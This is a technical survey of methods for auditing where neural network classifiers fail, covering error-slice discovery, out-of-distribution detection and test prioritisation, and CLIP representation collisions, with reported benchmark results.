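On the benchmark by Eyuboglu and colleagues, InfEmbed did better than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and failure type. For rare subclasses in photographs, 65% of InfEmbed's top ten images belonged to the planted slice, compared with 40% for Domino. In a version of SpotCheck with fewer features, InfEmbed found 91% of the slices, but 15% of the groups it returned were false, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot.

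One slice InfEmbed found in an ImageNet classifier combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that did most to increase the errors all contained clock hands, which look rather like thin snakes, so the grouping had an explanation even though it would look like a mistake by the usual standard of coherence. In another test, the researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to all the training X-rays of one age group. InfEmbed found the resulting errors on unmarked X-rays, and about 80% of the most harmful training images it listed carried the added mark.

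Wrong labels may also cause a group of errors. In a set of news stories, InfEmbed returned a group of 139 that the model almost always got wrong. Most were labelled "science and technology", but the model classified them as "business". They were about technology companies, and Wang and colleagues think the labels may have been wrong. A person must make such judgements, and must also decide which feature of the harmful training examples caused the errors. InfEmbed can't find a kind of error that doesn't occur in the labelled test data.

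### Slices based on concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) searches the model's own calculations for the reason for its errors. It works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can name, such as the size of a bird, and then compute the label from those predictions. An auditor can overwrite a predicted concept and see how the output changes.

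CB-SLICE starts with the inputs the model gets wrong. It overwrites each concept in turn and, for each class, keeps the concepts with the largest expected effect on the output. It then clusters the errors by the model's scores for these concepts, favouring groups that share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. It describes each group by the concepts that most affect whether an input belongs to it.

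The first step tests whether a feature drives the output, which distances alone can't do. But it measures how much the output changes, not whether the change corrects the error. It also weights each change by the probability the model assigns to the new value. If the model is 99% sure that an absent concept is present, the correction gets a weight of only 1%, so the method could overlook a concept about which the model is confidently wrong.

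Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known failures. Between 78% and 100% of the top ten images in its best-matching groups belonged to the known slices, depending on the dataset and how they trained the model. On the same models, Domino scored between 41% and 86%, and the Spotlight never exceeded 20%. d'Eon and colleagues had expected trouble with one of these datasets, in which a model can tell land birds from water birds by the background. If the model's representation mostly captures the background, no region will contain mainly one type of bird. But they had also suspected that an earlier comparison ran the Spotlight with poor settings, which may explain part of the gap here too.

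The concepts sometimes gave a more precise explanation than the known bias. In one slice, the model mistook land birds for water birds because it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds. The background alone didn't explain the errors, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In other slices, the model predicted all the listed concepts correctly but still got the label wrong, often because the combination was rare in training, so the errors came from the readout rather than the representation.

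CB-SLICE needs people or another model to supply a suitable list of concepts. For all four datasets, the list included the concepts that defined the known failures, such as the background behind a bird. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the method would find a failure that nobody had thought to name. The method also doesn't work directly on an ordinary network, which has no layer of named concepts.

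### Slices in language models

Zhang and colleagues let a person decide which examples belong together in a group, or slice. Their method learns to recognise a slice from a few examples and then selects more for the person to judge, usually those classified with the least confidence. They tested it on online comments using activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, both as raw values from a late layer and as sparse autoencoder features.

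The method learned to recognise comments about women or Christians from a few hundred answers. Groups defined by readers' reactions, such as disagreement or sadness, were harder to recognise, and results for some barely improved with fewer than 1,000 answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that groups with similar wording are easier to identify. For the "disagree" group, a small neural network on the raw activations gave the best result, 85.8% accuracy after 250 answers. A simpler classifier reached 81.0% with the raw activations and 3,500 answers, and 83.0% with the autoencoder features and 1,000 answers.

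These figures measure how well the method recognises members of groups that people had already defined. They don't show that the language model fails on those groups, or that the method would find a group nobody had thought of. The simpler classifier did better with the autoencoder features, but the best result came from the raw activations, so the results depend on the classifier as well as the representation.

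## Searching for inputs that look unusual to the model

Slice discovery needs a label for every input it searches. An auditor with a million unlabelled photographs and enough money to label a thousand must choose which thousand to label. A common rule is to pick the inputs whose activations lie farthest from those of the training data. Training fits the network to its examples and does little to control its behavior on other inputs, so errors should be more common far from those examples.

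An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data or is of a different kind. If a network can label images only as cats or dogs, any label it gives an aeroplane is a failure. A blurred photograph of a cat is also unusual, but the network may still label it correctly. Networks also make many errors on ordinary inputs. Researchers have therefore tested distance scores both on detecting out-of-distribution inputs and on ranking inputs by how likely the model is to get them wrong, and a score can do well on one task and badly on the other.

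### Measuring how unusual an input is

The simplest score uses nearest neighbours. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) takes representations from the next-to-last layer, scales each to length 1, and measures the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. An input counts as out-of-distribution if this distance exceeds a threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) calculates the same distance for every reference input and sets the threshold so that, for example, 95% of these distances fall below it.

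Mahalanobis distance instead summarises each class by its average representation, μ, and uses one table, Σ, of how activations vary within classes. The score is the smallest squared distance to any class:

D² = min over classes c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

Mahalanobis distance is the whitened distance described earlier, measured from the class averages. Suppose Model A has learned to sort many circles and squares by shape. The circles average (0, 1) and the squares (0, −1). Within each class, the colour number has a variance of 9, the shape number has a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. An unusually deep red circle at (6, 1) and an unfamiliar shape at (0, 3) are both closest to the circles, with D² = 6²/9 = 4 for the red circle and D² = 2²/0.25 = 16 for the unfamiliar shape. In ordinary distance, the red circle is three times as far from the average circle as the unfamiliar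 shape is. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because colour varies much more than shape within each class.

Software engineers use a family of similar scores called surprise adequacy. The distance-based version finds the training input of the predicted class that is closest to the new input. It then divides the distance between the two by the distance from that training input to the closest one of any other class. If the training data were just the four coloured shapes and Model A labelled an input at (3, 0.2) a circle, the closest circle would be the red one, 0.8 away. The closest shape to the red circle that isn't a circle is the red square, 2 away, so the score would be 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. Other versions estimate how densely the training activations fill the area around the input, or use Mahalanobis distance.

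Neuron coverage is adapted from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program their tests have run. The simplest version counts the neurons that an input activates above a set level. Another counts the neurons whose activation falls outside the range observed in training. The auditor then favours inputs with high coverage, or inputs that cover neurons no earlier test has covered.

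### Which inputs to label first

An auditor can also ignore the internal activations and use only the output probabilities, which the softmax function produces. The plain softmax score is 1 minus the highest probability. DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020, is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If a network gives two classes 60% and 40%, the plain softmax score is 0.40 and the DeepGini score is 0.48. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the scores are 0.01 and about 0.02.

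Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared DeepGini with 38 other ways of ranking inputs. They trained 100 networks for each of four tasks, three with images and one with film reviews. For each task, they ranked an ordinary test set and a larger one that included corrupted inputs, such as noisy images and reviews with typing errors.

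Their measure, the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), is high when the misclassified inputs come early in the ranking. A random order scores about 50%. The best possible score falls as the error rate rises. If a network gets 30% of its inputs wrong, a perfect ranking scores 85%. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the ordinary test set and the second is for the set with corrupted inputs. The last column gives the best result among the eight coverage scores that Weiss and Tonella tabulated.

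| Task | Plain softmax | Distance-based surprise | Best neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% / 88.1% | 92.5% / 69.7% | 56.9% / 70.4% |
| Clothing | 86.4% / 72.3% | 76.7% / 71.5% | 50.5% / 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 70.8% / 68.8% | 61.2% / 57.9% | 50.4% / 50.8% |
| Film reviews | 73.5% / 68.9% | 66.2% / 65.2% | 60.1% / 54.0% |

The softmax-based scores beat surprise adequacy and neuron coverage, and the differences were large and highly statistically significant. DeepGini was no better than plain softmax. The softmax scores were also much faster to compute. Ranking the digits took about one second with plain softmax and almost 18 minutes with distance-based surprise.

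Feng and colleagues had already found that DeepGini beat the other two families, surprise adequacy and coverage, but part of their evidence came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail. Such an attack often stops once a wrong class is narrowly ahead. That leaves the top probabilities close together, which is the pattern DeepGini detects. DeepGini scored over 98% in those tests, compared with 87.8% when Weiss and Tonella used corrupted digits. It still beat both families on this fairer test.

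Surprise adequacy did better at choosing inputs for retraining, which fits what it measures, since the goal there is to find material that the training data lack. Distance-based surprise showed no statistically significant difference from the softmax scores on this task. The gains were small. On the film reviews with corrupted inputs, retraining on the inputs it chose improved accuracy by 0.48 percentage points more than retraining on random ones, compared with 0.38 for plain softmax.

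### Combining distance with doubt

Distance from the training data can't reveal an error on an input that lies between two classes and close to both. Softmax scores usually can, but they may miss an input that is far from all the training data and still gets a confident label. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces DuFP, a method that combines ambiguity between classes with distance from the training data and calculates both from distances in the next-to-last layer.

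For each class, DuFP finds the distance r from the new input to its k-th nearest training neighbour in that class, with k proportional to the number of training examples, n. In a space with d dimensions, the ambiguity score is

(r_predicted / r_rival)^d × (n_rival / n_predicted)

where the rival is the most probable other class according to the same distances. The atypicality score is proportional to r_predicted^d. Suppose the classes are equally large. If both distances are 0.5, the input is ambiguous but typical. If they are 3 and 6, it is less ambiguous but much more atypical. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and normally gives ambiguity a weight of 0.8 and atypicality 0.2.

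The study compared DuFP with 23 other methods, 22 of which could rank a whole test set. On six image and text datasets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version, DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second highest in the other four. Its average rank was 1.2, and the next best methods averaged 5.8. Two of those methods were simple output scores, the entropy of the predicted probabilities and the margin between the two highest probabilities.

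On ordinary data, DuFP did modestly better than plain softmax. APFD rose from 83.7% to 87.5% on clothing, from 77.1% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 86.9% to 87.4% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The largest gains came on adversarial data, including a rise from 50.3% to 65.8% on photographs of house numbers. Softmax did no better than chance there, probably because many of the attacks changed images enough that the model gave the wrong label a high probability.

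Methods based on output probabilities took less than a tenth of a second on every dataset, compared with 11 seconds to 19 minutes for DuFP, and they ranked above most of the more elaborate methods. The surprise scores finished near the bottom, but Li, Chen and colleagues tested them only in a coverage form, which divides the surprise values into bands and picks inputs that fill new bands instead of starting with the most surprising input. In Weiss and Tonella's tests, this form had reduced the APFD of distance-based surprise on ordinary digits from 92% to about 65%. The 2026 ranking therefore doesn't show where the original surprise scores would rank.

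It also leaves out methods that need records from training. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026), for example, ranks inputs using differences between copies of the network saved at different points in training.

DuFP's success shows that internal distances contain useful information about errors, but most of it comes from comparing classes. DuFP generally did best with an intermediate weight, but Li, Chen and colleagues describe ambiguity as the main signal. On the ImageNet subset, which has many classes and few examples of each, they chose a weight of only 0.01 for atypicality.

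### Whether unusual means new

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) raises a more basic objection to using a classifier this way. A distance score measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and a softmax score measures whether the model's prediction is uncertain among the known labels. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and nothing in its training requires it to learn the features that would separate those classes from everything else.

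In their simplest experiment, they trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' representations overlapped almost completely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen new input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

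They next estimated how much error would remain with any distance score. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of images from outside its classes. For each network and collection, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the network's representations of ImageNet images from those of the outside images. A real detector has no outside examples to train on, so they treated this classifier, which they called an oracle, as an upper limit on performance. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. In a later test of larger models, the oracle error was still more than 5% on the collection closest to ImageNet, even for the largest model, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data.

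A second part of the error came from directions in the space that don't help distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. When Li, Lu and colleagues limited Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the new images to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on the others. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't choose the directions in advance.

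Across 14 models, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images also accepted an average of 66.5% of new images. Ordinary images that showed several objects often received uncertain predictions because more than one label was correct, and softmax scores could barely distinguish them from new images (AUROC of about 0.6).

The obvious remedies brought limited gains:

- Combining distances with output scores helped on some collections and not on others.
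- Training a network to be unsure about a set of outside images improved detection in most tests, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.
- Adding a class for "anything else" worked only for things like the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, put bottles and cans in that class but not hamsters and mice.

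Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method for detecting unusual inputs can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about where those inputs come from. A source other than the training data could always produce inputs just like the ones a detector accepts as ordinary.

The oracle results are a weaker limit than the word "irreducible" suggests, because the oracle was linear and used only the last layer before the output. A more flexible classifier, or one that used an earlier layer, might still separate some of the inputs the oracle confused. But no detector that relies on the model's representations can recover directions that training has removed from every layer.

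For an auditor, missing a new input also matters only if the model gets it wrong. The dogs are a clear failure because the network has no correct label for them and they look like ordinary cats to it. A less worrying result came from a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted as familiar about 95% of the sentence pairs from a different collection, drawn from image captions. Those pairs pose the same kind of question, so the model may have answered many of them correctly.

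### Missing features and new ones

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that these detectors work as well as they do because they respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. An aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs activates few of the features for fur, ears or snouts, so a detector can flag it from this weak response even if the classifier has no feature for wings.

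A search for unusual activations can miss failures on inputs that combine familiar and new features. Suppose a model that responds only to colour and shape receives a picture of a red circle with a word printed on it. The word doesn't affect the model's activations, so the picture has the same representation as a plain red circle. If the word changes the correct answer, the model fails, and the search won't flag the picture because its activations are ordinary.

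*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) similarly finds that anomaly detection methods based only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network captures poorly. Its own method reduced the number of misses by treating whatever the familiar features can't explain about an input as possible evidence of something new. This requires information from outside the familiar features, so measuring distances among them isn't enough.

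Some information about new things may be present in the representation and get lost only at the readout. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) suggest in *COSTARR* that the readout's small weights suppress features that don't help distinguish the known classes, even when those features could help identify an unknown class. They improved detection on several types of network by comparing features before and after this weighting. Their result suggests that detectors could make better use of existing representations, though the method can't recover features the network never computed.

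A model can confidently mistake a new category for a similar one it knows, which Lang (2024) calls a "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. Neither distance nor softmax is likely to flag such an input. These may be among the most serious errors for an auditor because the model makes them with high confidence.

### Where distance scores work well

Distance scores can work very well when the known classes form tight groups and the network represents how new inputs differ from them. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) trained a network to recognise six classes of samples from an electronic nose, a device that measures gases. The known classes were easy to separate. Mahalanobis distance in a layer of only five neurons distinguished samples outside these classes from known ones with an AUROC of 0.971. With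 a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of known samples, it caught 87.3% of the new ones. The same network's softmax score did far worse. Two simpler classifiers that were not neural networks came close to the distance score, so the task may have been fairly easy.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern in such results by comparing many scores on image classifiers, with the outside datasets sorted into near, middle and far groups. Simple probability scores were best at finding misclassified images, in line with Weiss and Tonella. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were best at detecting outside images in the near group, and scores based on the geometry of the representations became more competitive as the images grew less similar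 to the training data.

The best choice also depended on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly the training classes clustered and how well they lined up with the readout's weights, and used only these measurements to predict a shortlist of detectors for a different type of network. The shortlist reduced the shortfall from the best available result by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single detector. They also cite earlier work in which Mahalanobis distance performed unreliably on ImageNet until researchers rescaled the representations. These findings weaken the argument that the whole approach is misguided, since an auditor can choose a suitable detector without seeing any outside data, but even the best detector still makes errors.

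### A benchmark with the wrong answers

Some reported failures of these detectors come from mistakes in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examined a detector that switches off parts of a language model and measures how the representation of a document changes. On a benchmark of scanned documents, its AUROC was 0.326, much worse than guessing. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours also did poorly, at 0.555 and 0.634. Yet a linear classifier with access to the labels perfectly separated the supposedly new documents from the rest.

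The new documents were memos, but the model's training data and the detectors' reference data already contained memos. The detectors therefore correctly scored memos as familiar, and the benchmark counted this as an error. Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data, retrained the model and repeated the test. The three scores rose to 0.911, 0.937 and 0.924. He confirmed the pattern with other document types and with newsgroup posts, training 35 new models in all.

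He then turned the contradiction into a test for contamination, which flags a benchmark if a classifier with labels separates the new class almost perfectly but the best distance score has an AUROC below 0.65. The test caught 18 of 20 benchmarks that he had deliberately contaminated and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones. The clearest evidence came from removing only the new class from the reference data while keeping the same model and class, which raised the best distance score's AUROC from 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00.

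This kind of contamination explains few of the known failures. Among 24 standard combinations of model and outside dataset, the test flagged only one, a clean but difficult case in which the outside images closely resembled the training classes. Balachandran also cites a different problem that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in widely used ImageNet tests. Some collections of supposedly new images mostly showed objects from the known classes, so a detector could lose points for recognising them correctly.

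Even on clean benchmarks, the representations contained more than a detector could find without labels. Across 19 clean settings, the classifier trained with labels reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. The best score without labels nearly matched it when the new inputs were very different, such as house numbers shown to a model trained on CIFAR-10. The gap was usually between 0.02 and 0.10 for more similar inputs, and it reached 0.29 for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. A detector fitted only to ordinary data can measure how far an input is from that data, but it has no information about which direction separates that data from the new inputs.

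A distance search can miss failures on familiar material. If the training set had contained hundreds of memos with the wrong label, the model would probably have learned the error and repeated it on new memos. The new memos would lie close to the training data, so the search would put them near the bottom of the list of inputs to check.

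## Searching for inputs the model wrongly treats as the same

Mislabelled training examples are one reason a distance search can treat a failure as familiar. Another is a collision, where the model has dropped the feature that distinguishes the failing input from an ordinary one, so the two have nearly the same representation.

### Why a collision can hide a failure

Let h(x) be the representation of an input x at the chosen layer, and suppose the output depends on x only through h(x). The output is then g(h(x)), where g is the readout. The argument has four steps:

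1. If h(x) = h(x′), then g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)), so the model gives both inputs the same output.
2. If x and x′ call for different outputs, at least one of them gets a wrong one.
3. An audit score computed from h alone is some function s(h(x)), so s(h(x)) = s(h(x′)).
4. The audit therefore flags both inputs or neither, and can't tell the error from the correct answer.

Step 3 also applies to scores that compare an input with other inputs, such as novelty scores, because x and x′ are equally far from everything else in the space. Later layers can't recover the difference either, as Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) note in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

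Suppose Model C's readout labels both of its red inputs "circle", and every red training example was a circle. The red square would be at distance 0 from a training example, so a novelty score would rank it among the least novel inputs in the pool. If the auditor replaced every red circle in the pool with a red square, the table of distances would stay the same.

An audit may still flag both inputs, for example because they lie near a known error, and a person who checked them would then find the failure. But the auditor can't find such failures just by listing pairs at distance zero, because a good shape classifier might correctly give a large red circle and a small one the same representation. The representation alone doesn't show which of the dropped differences matter.

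The argument has limits, because real collisions are rarely exact. Suppose Model C shrank shape to almost nothing instead of dropping it, so that the red circle was at (3, 0.01) and the red square at (3, −0.01). Their cosine similarity would be about 0.99998, yet a readout that checked the sign of the second number would still sort them perfectly. Nearness guarantees similar outputs only if the readout can't magnify small differences much. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the representation, then

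‖g(h(x)) − g(h(x′))‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

A large L makes this guarantee almost useless, and a readout that jumps from one label to another at zero has no finite L.

The output may also depend on information that bypasses the chosen layer. Many networks have connections that skip layers, so a difference between two inputs that the chosen layer has lost may still reach the output from an earlier layer. For this reason, Feather and colleagues matched activations only at stages where all the branches of such a network come together.

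Information from outside the representation can also distinguish inputs that the model represents as the same. With labels, a method like Domino can separate Model C's red squares from its red circles. The raw inputs also differ, but almost any two photographs do, so the auditor needs a way to judge which differences are important.

### A second model as a reference

One option is to ask whether another model keeps the two inputs apart. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, did this for sentences encoded by CLIP. Many image generators convert a prompt into a CLIP representation before drawing anything. If CLIP represents two prompts alike, the generator will probably draw similar pictures for both. Their system, MultiMon, has three steps:

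1. It compares every pair of sentences in a collection and considers only those with a similarity below 0.7 in a separate text model, DistilRoBERTa. From these, it keeps the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity.
2. It gives the pairs to a language model, which describes the general kinds of failure they suggest.
3. It has a language model write new pairs that fit each description, and checks whether CLIP represents these alike too.

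MultiMon used GPT-4 and two collections of sentences to find 14 kinds of failure, including confusion about negation, quantities and spatial relationships. For instance, CLIP gave similar representations to "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". When the researchers asked language models for likely failures without giving them the sentence pairs from the search, they got only 2 of the 14, so most of the findings depended on the search.

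To test whether the collisions affected behaviour, Tong and colleagues generated 100 sentence pairs with MultiMon and 100 with a baseline that started from random pairs of captions but otherwise followed the same steps. One of four image generators produced pictures for each pair. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which method each pair came from, judged whether the pictures matched the sentences. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% of the baseline's. The failure rate also rose with CLIP similarity, and 65% of pairs failed at a similarity of about 0.88.

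This is good evidence that the search finds failures, but weaker evidence that CLIP causes all of them. Negation and exact quantities may be hard for an image generator whatever its text encoder. The researchers tried 27 prompts from their paper's figures on two generators that use other encoders, DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, and about 70% failed on each. The encoders may share blind spots, as Tong and colleagues suggest, or the prompts may be difficult for some other reason. But when the researchers ran the whole search on T5, DeepFloyd's text encoder, they found some failures specific to it. For example, ambiguous pronouns caused errors in DeepFloyd but not in a generator based on CLIP.

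The reference model only flags pairs to examine. The sentences "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion" could reasonably produce the same still picture, but not the same video. Someone has to decide whether the difference matters for the task. MultiMon can't find pairs that DistilRoBERTa also represents as alike, or kinds of sentences missing from the collection.

### Image pairs that CLIP hardly distinguishes

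*Eyes Wide Shut* (2024) applies the same idea to pictures. Its reference is DINOv2, an image model trained without text. The researchers searched two large image collections for what they call CLIP-blind pairs, which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They then wrote simple questions about the differences they could see in each pair, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

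The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing between two options gives 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Among the models in the original test, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people. Those models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

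The researchers sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and made a version for CLIP models with 15 image pairs of each type. The original CLIP matched about 20% of the pairs to the right captions, and the best of the larger or newer CLIP models matched 39%. Greater size and more training data clearly helped with only two of the nine types. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two language models that receive images through a CLIP encoder, tended to do badly on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This suggests that they inherit the encoder's weaknesses, although nine types is a small sample, and some types may be harder for any model.

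*SafetyPairs* (2025) reports a similar link for individual image pairs. The closer two images were in CLIP's space, the more often LLaVA-1.5 misjudged whether they were safe.

### Differences that survive in nearly identical representations

These results led to the view that CLIP had lost the visual details. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, argue that a high cosine similarity doesn't establish this. In their example, the representations (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 361/365, or about 0.989, even though the numbers are in reverse order. A readout that subtracted the first number from the third would get 2 for one input and −2 for the other. The similarity is high because both representations have the same large average, which centring would remove.

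The researchers then tested two real models, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, on pairs of photographs that show the same objects in different positions, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. For each photograph, the models had to choose the correct caption from two options. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same image encoder as CLIP, with its weights unchanged.

| Position of the object | CLIP similarity | CLIP, both correct | LLaVA-1.5, both correct |
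|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right (first set) | 0.995 | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| On or under | 0.971 | 23.3% | 60.2% |
| Left or right (second set) | 0.955 | 10.8% | 100% |
| In front or behind | 0.902 | 7.8% | 97.1% |

In the first row, CLIP scores far below the 25% expected from independent guesses because it usually gives both photographs the same caption, which makes one answer right and the other wrong. LLaVA-1.5 gets nearly all of these pairs right, so the encoder must preserve the difference between left and right.

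The result depends on the readout. Phi-3-V, another language model with a frozen image encoder, got all the left-or-right pairs correct but only 13.7% of the front-or-behind pairs. The wording of the question also affected LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, and Li, Koh and Du used wordings that worked well because they wanted to know what a model could extract. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data left it near chance, even with a stronger text encoder. Li, Koh and Du suspect the problem lies in CLIP's use of a single dot product to match images with captions. They did not retrain CLIP from scratch, so this explanation is tentative.

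The similarity score compares one list of numbers for each whole image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives a separate list for each of 576 patches. The difference between left and right might be preserved in the patch lists but much weaker, or even absent, in the single list. If so, any system that uses only the single list, such as an image search engine, could still treat the two photographs as the same.

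LLaVA-1.5 did badly on MMVP, with 25.3% of pairs correct. Li, Koh and Du therefore tried an easier test, in which the model only had to favour the first caption more strongly for the first image than for the second. LLaVA-1.5 passed for 73.3% of pairs and CLIP for 64.0%, while chance is 50%. LLaVA-1.5 would get its score if it distinguished about 47% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Many of the differences therefore reach the output but are too weak to change the answer, while others may be missing.

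Changing LLaVA-1.5's word selection to give the image more influence raised its score to 31.3%. Earlier work had reached the same score by adding DINOv2 features to the encoder. So an auditor can't tell from the failure alone which part of the system to repair.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, and was right 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the dataset. They then trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image representations to identify the colour or other attribute of a given object. These classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time, even for combinations of object and attribute not seen in training.

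A classifier could do fairly well by detecting both colours and guessing which belongs to which object. To check for this, the researchers trained an encoder to recognise the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects. Classifiers trained on its representations reached only 66%, so ordinary CLIP therefore stores the links. A simple linear change to the text representations also improved how well images were matched to captions, which suggests that the failure lies mostly in how image and text representations are compared.

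These scenes are much simpler than most photographs, and the study didn't test left and right. But the study shows that two images can look like a collision because of how the readout compares them, even when the representation contains the information needed to tell them apart. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) adds that two images with opposite labels, such as a dog to the left of a table and the same dog to its right, may share so much other content that a high similarity is justified. The paper recommends looking for the directions that matter for a task instead of correcting the distances.

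However, some details do seem to be missing or very faint. *un2CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a generator that redraws an image from its CLIP representation. If a feature changes in the redrawn image, CLIP may have failed to record it, though the generator could also be at fault. The method then keeps the generator fixed and adjusts CLIP's image encoder to make the original images more probable given their representations. This improved CLIP's results on the CLIP-blind pairs, so the original encoder could have recorded more detail.

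An auditor who suspects a collision can train a classifier on the representation to detect the difference between the inputs. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains the information, and the failure more likely comes from the readout. If it fails, the information may be absent, or the classifier may not be flexible enough to detect it. The auditor needs labelled examples and has to know which difference to test.

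### Constructing collisions

Searching a collection can find only the collisions that the collection contains. Researchers can also construct them by changing an input while keeping its representation the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define the set of inputs that share layer i's activations with x as

{x\* : Fᵢ(x\*) = Fᵢ(x)}

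where Fᵢ is the network up to that layer. If an outside judge, such as a person, would assign x\* to a different class from x, the model has made a failure out of its own indifference to the change. The researchers call x\* an invariance-based adversarial example. The more familiar kind of adversarial example is the reverse, a change that alters the model's answer but not the true class.

To construct images that a model treats as exactly the same, the researchers built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a long list of numbers that fully determines the image, but uses only the first 1,000 to score the 1,000 classes. The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting images mostly looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same 1,000 probabilities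 as the first. The network was about as accurate as some standard classifiers, and a similar attack on an ordinary classifier, ResNet-152, produced approximate matches.

The full list kept all the information, so an auditor could see the difference by measuring distances there, but not by using only the class scores. A simpler experiment shows that the ignored numbers can be useful. A network had to tell whether a point lay on a small or a large sphere, and it classified every test point correctly. Yet the researchers could move a point from the small sphere to the large one without changing the prediction. A second classifier trained on the ignored numbers did not make the same mistake.

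Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training. If z_s is the part of the representation that determines the class scores and z_n is the rest, the information about the label y divides into

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The second term is label information that only the ignored part supplies. Ordinary training increases the first term, but once a few features predict the training labels well, it does little to make the classifier use the others. A proposed training method also penalises the model when the ignored part predicts the label, which pushes that information into the part the classifier uses.

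Training a model to resist small adversarial changes can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than ordinary ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) demonstrates this on handwritten digits, using models guaranteed to keep the same answer under any change below a certain size. Changes within that limit led a group of people to label the digits differently from the models. If a permitted change turns one digit into another, the model must misclassify one of the two, because its answer cannot change.

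### Letting people and other models judge the collisions

Feather and colleagues systematically tested constructed collisions, which they call model metamers, with human participants. The name comes from colour metamers, which are physically different mixtures of light that people see as the same colour. To make a model metamer, they recorded a natural image's activations at some stage of a network, then adjusted the pixels of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. They kept the result only if the network gave both inputs the same label and their activations matched much more closely than those of random pairs of training images.

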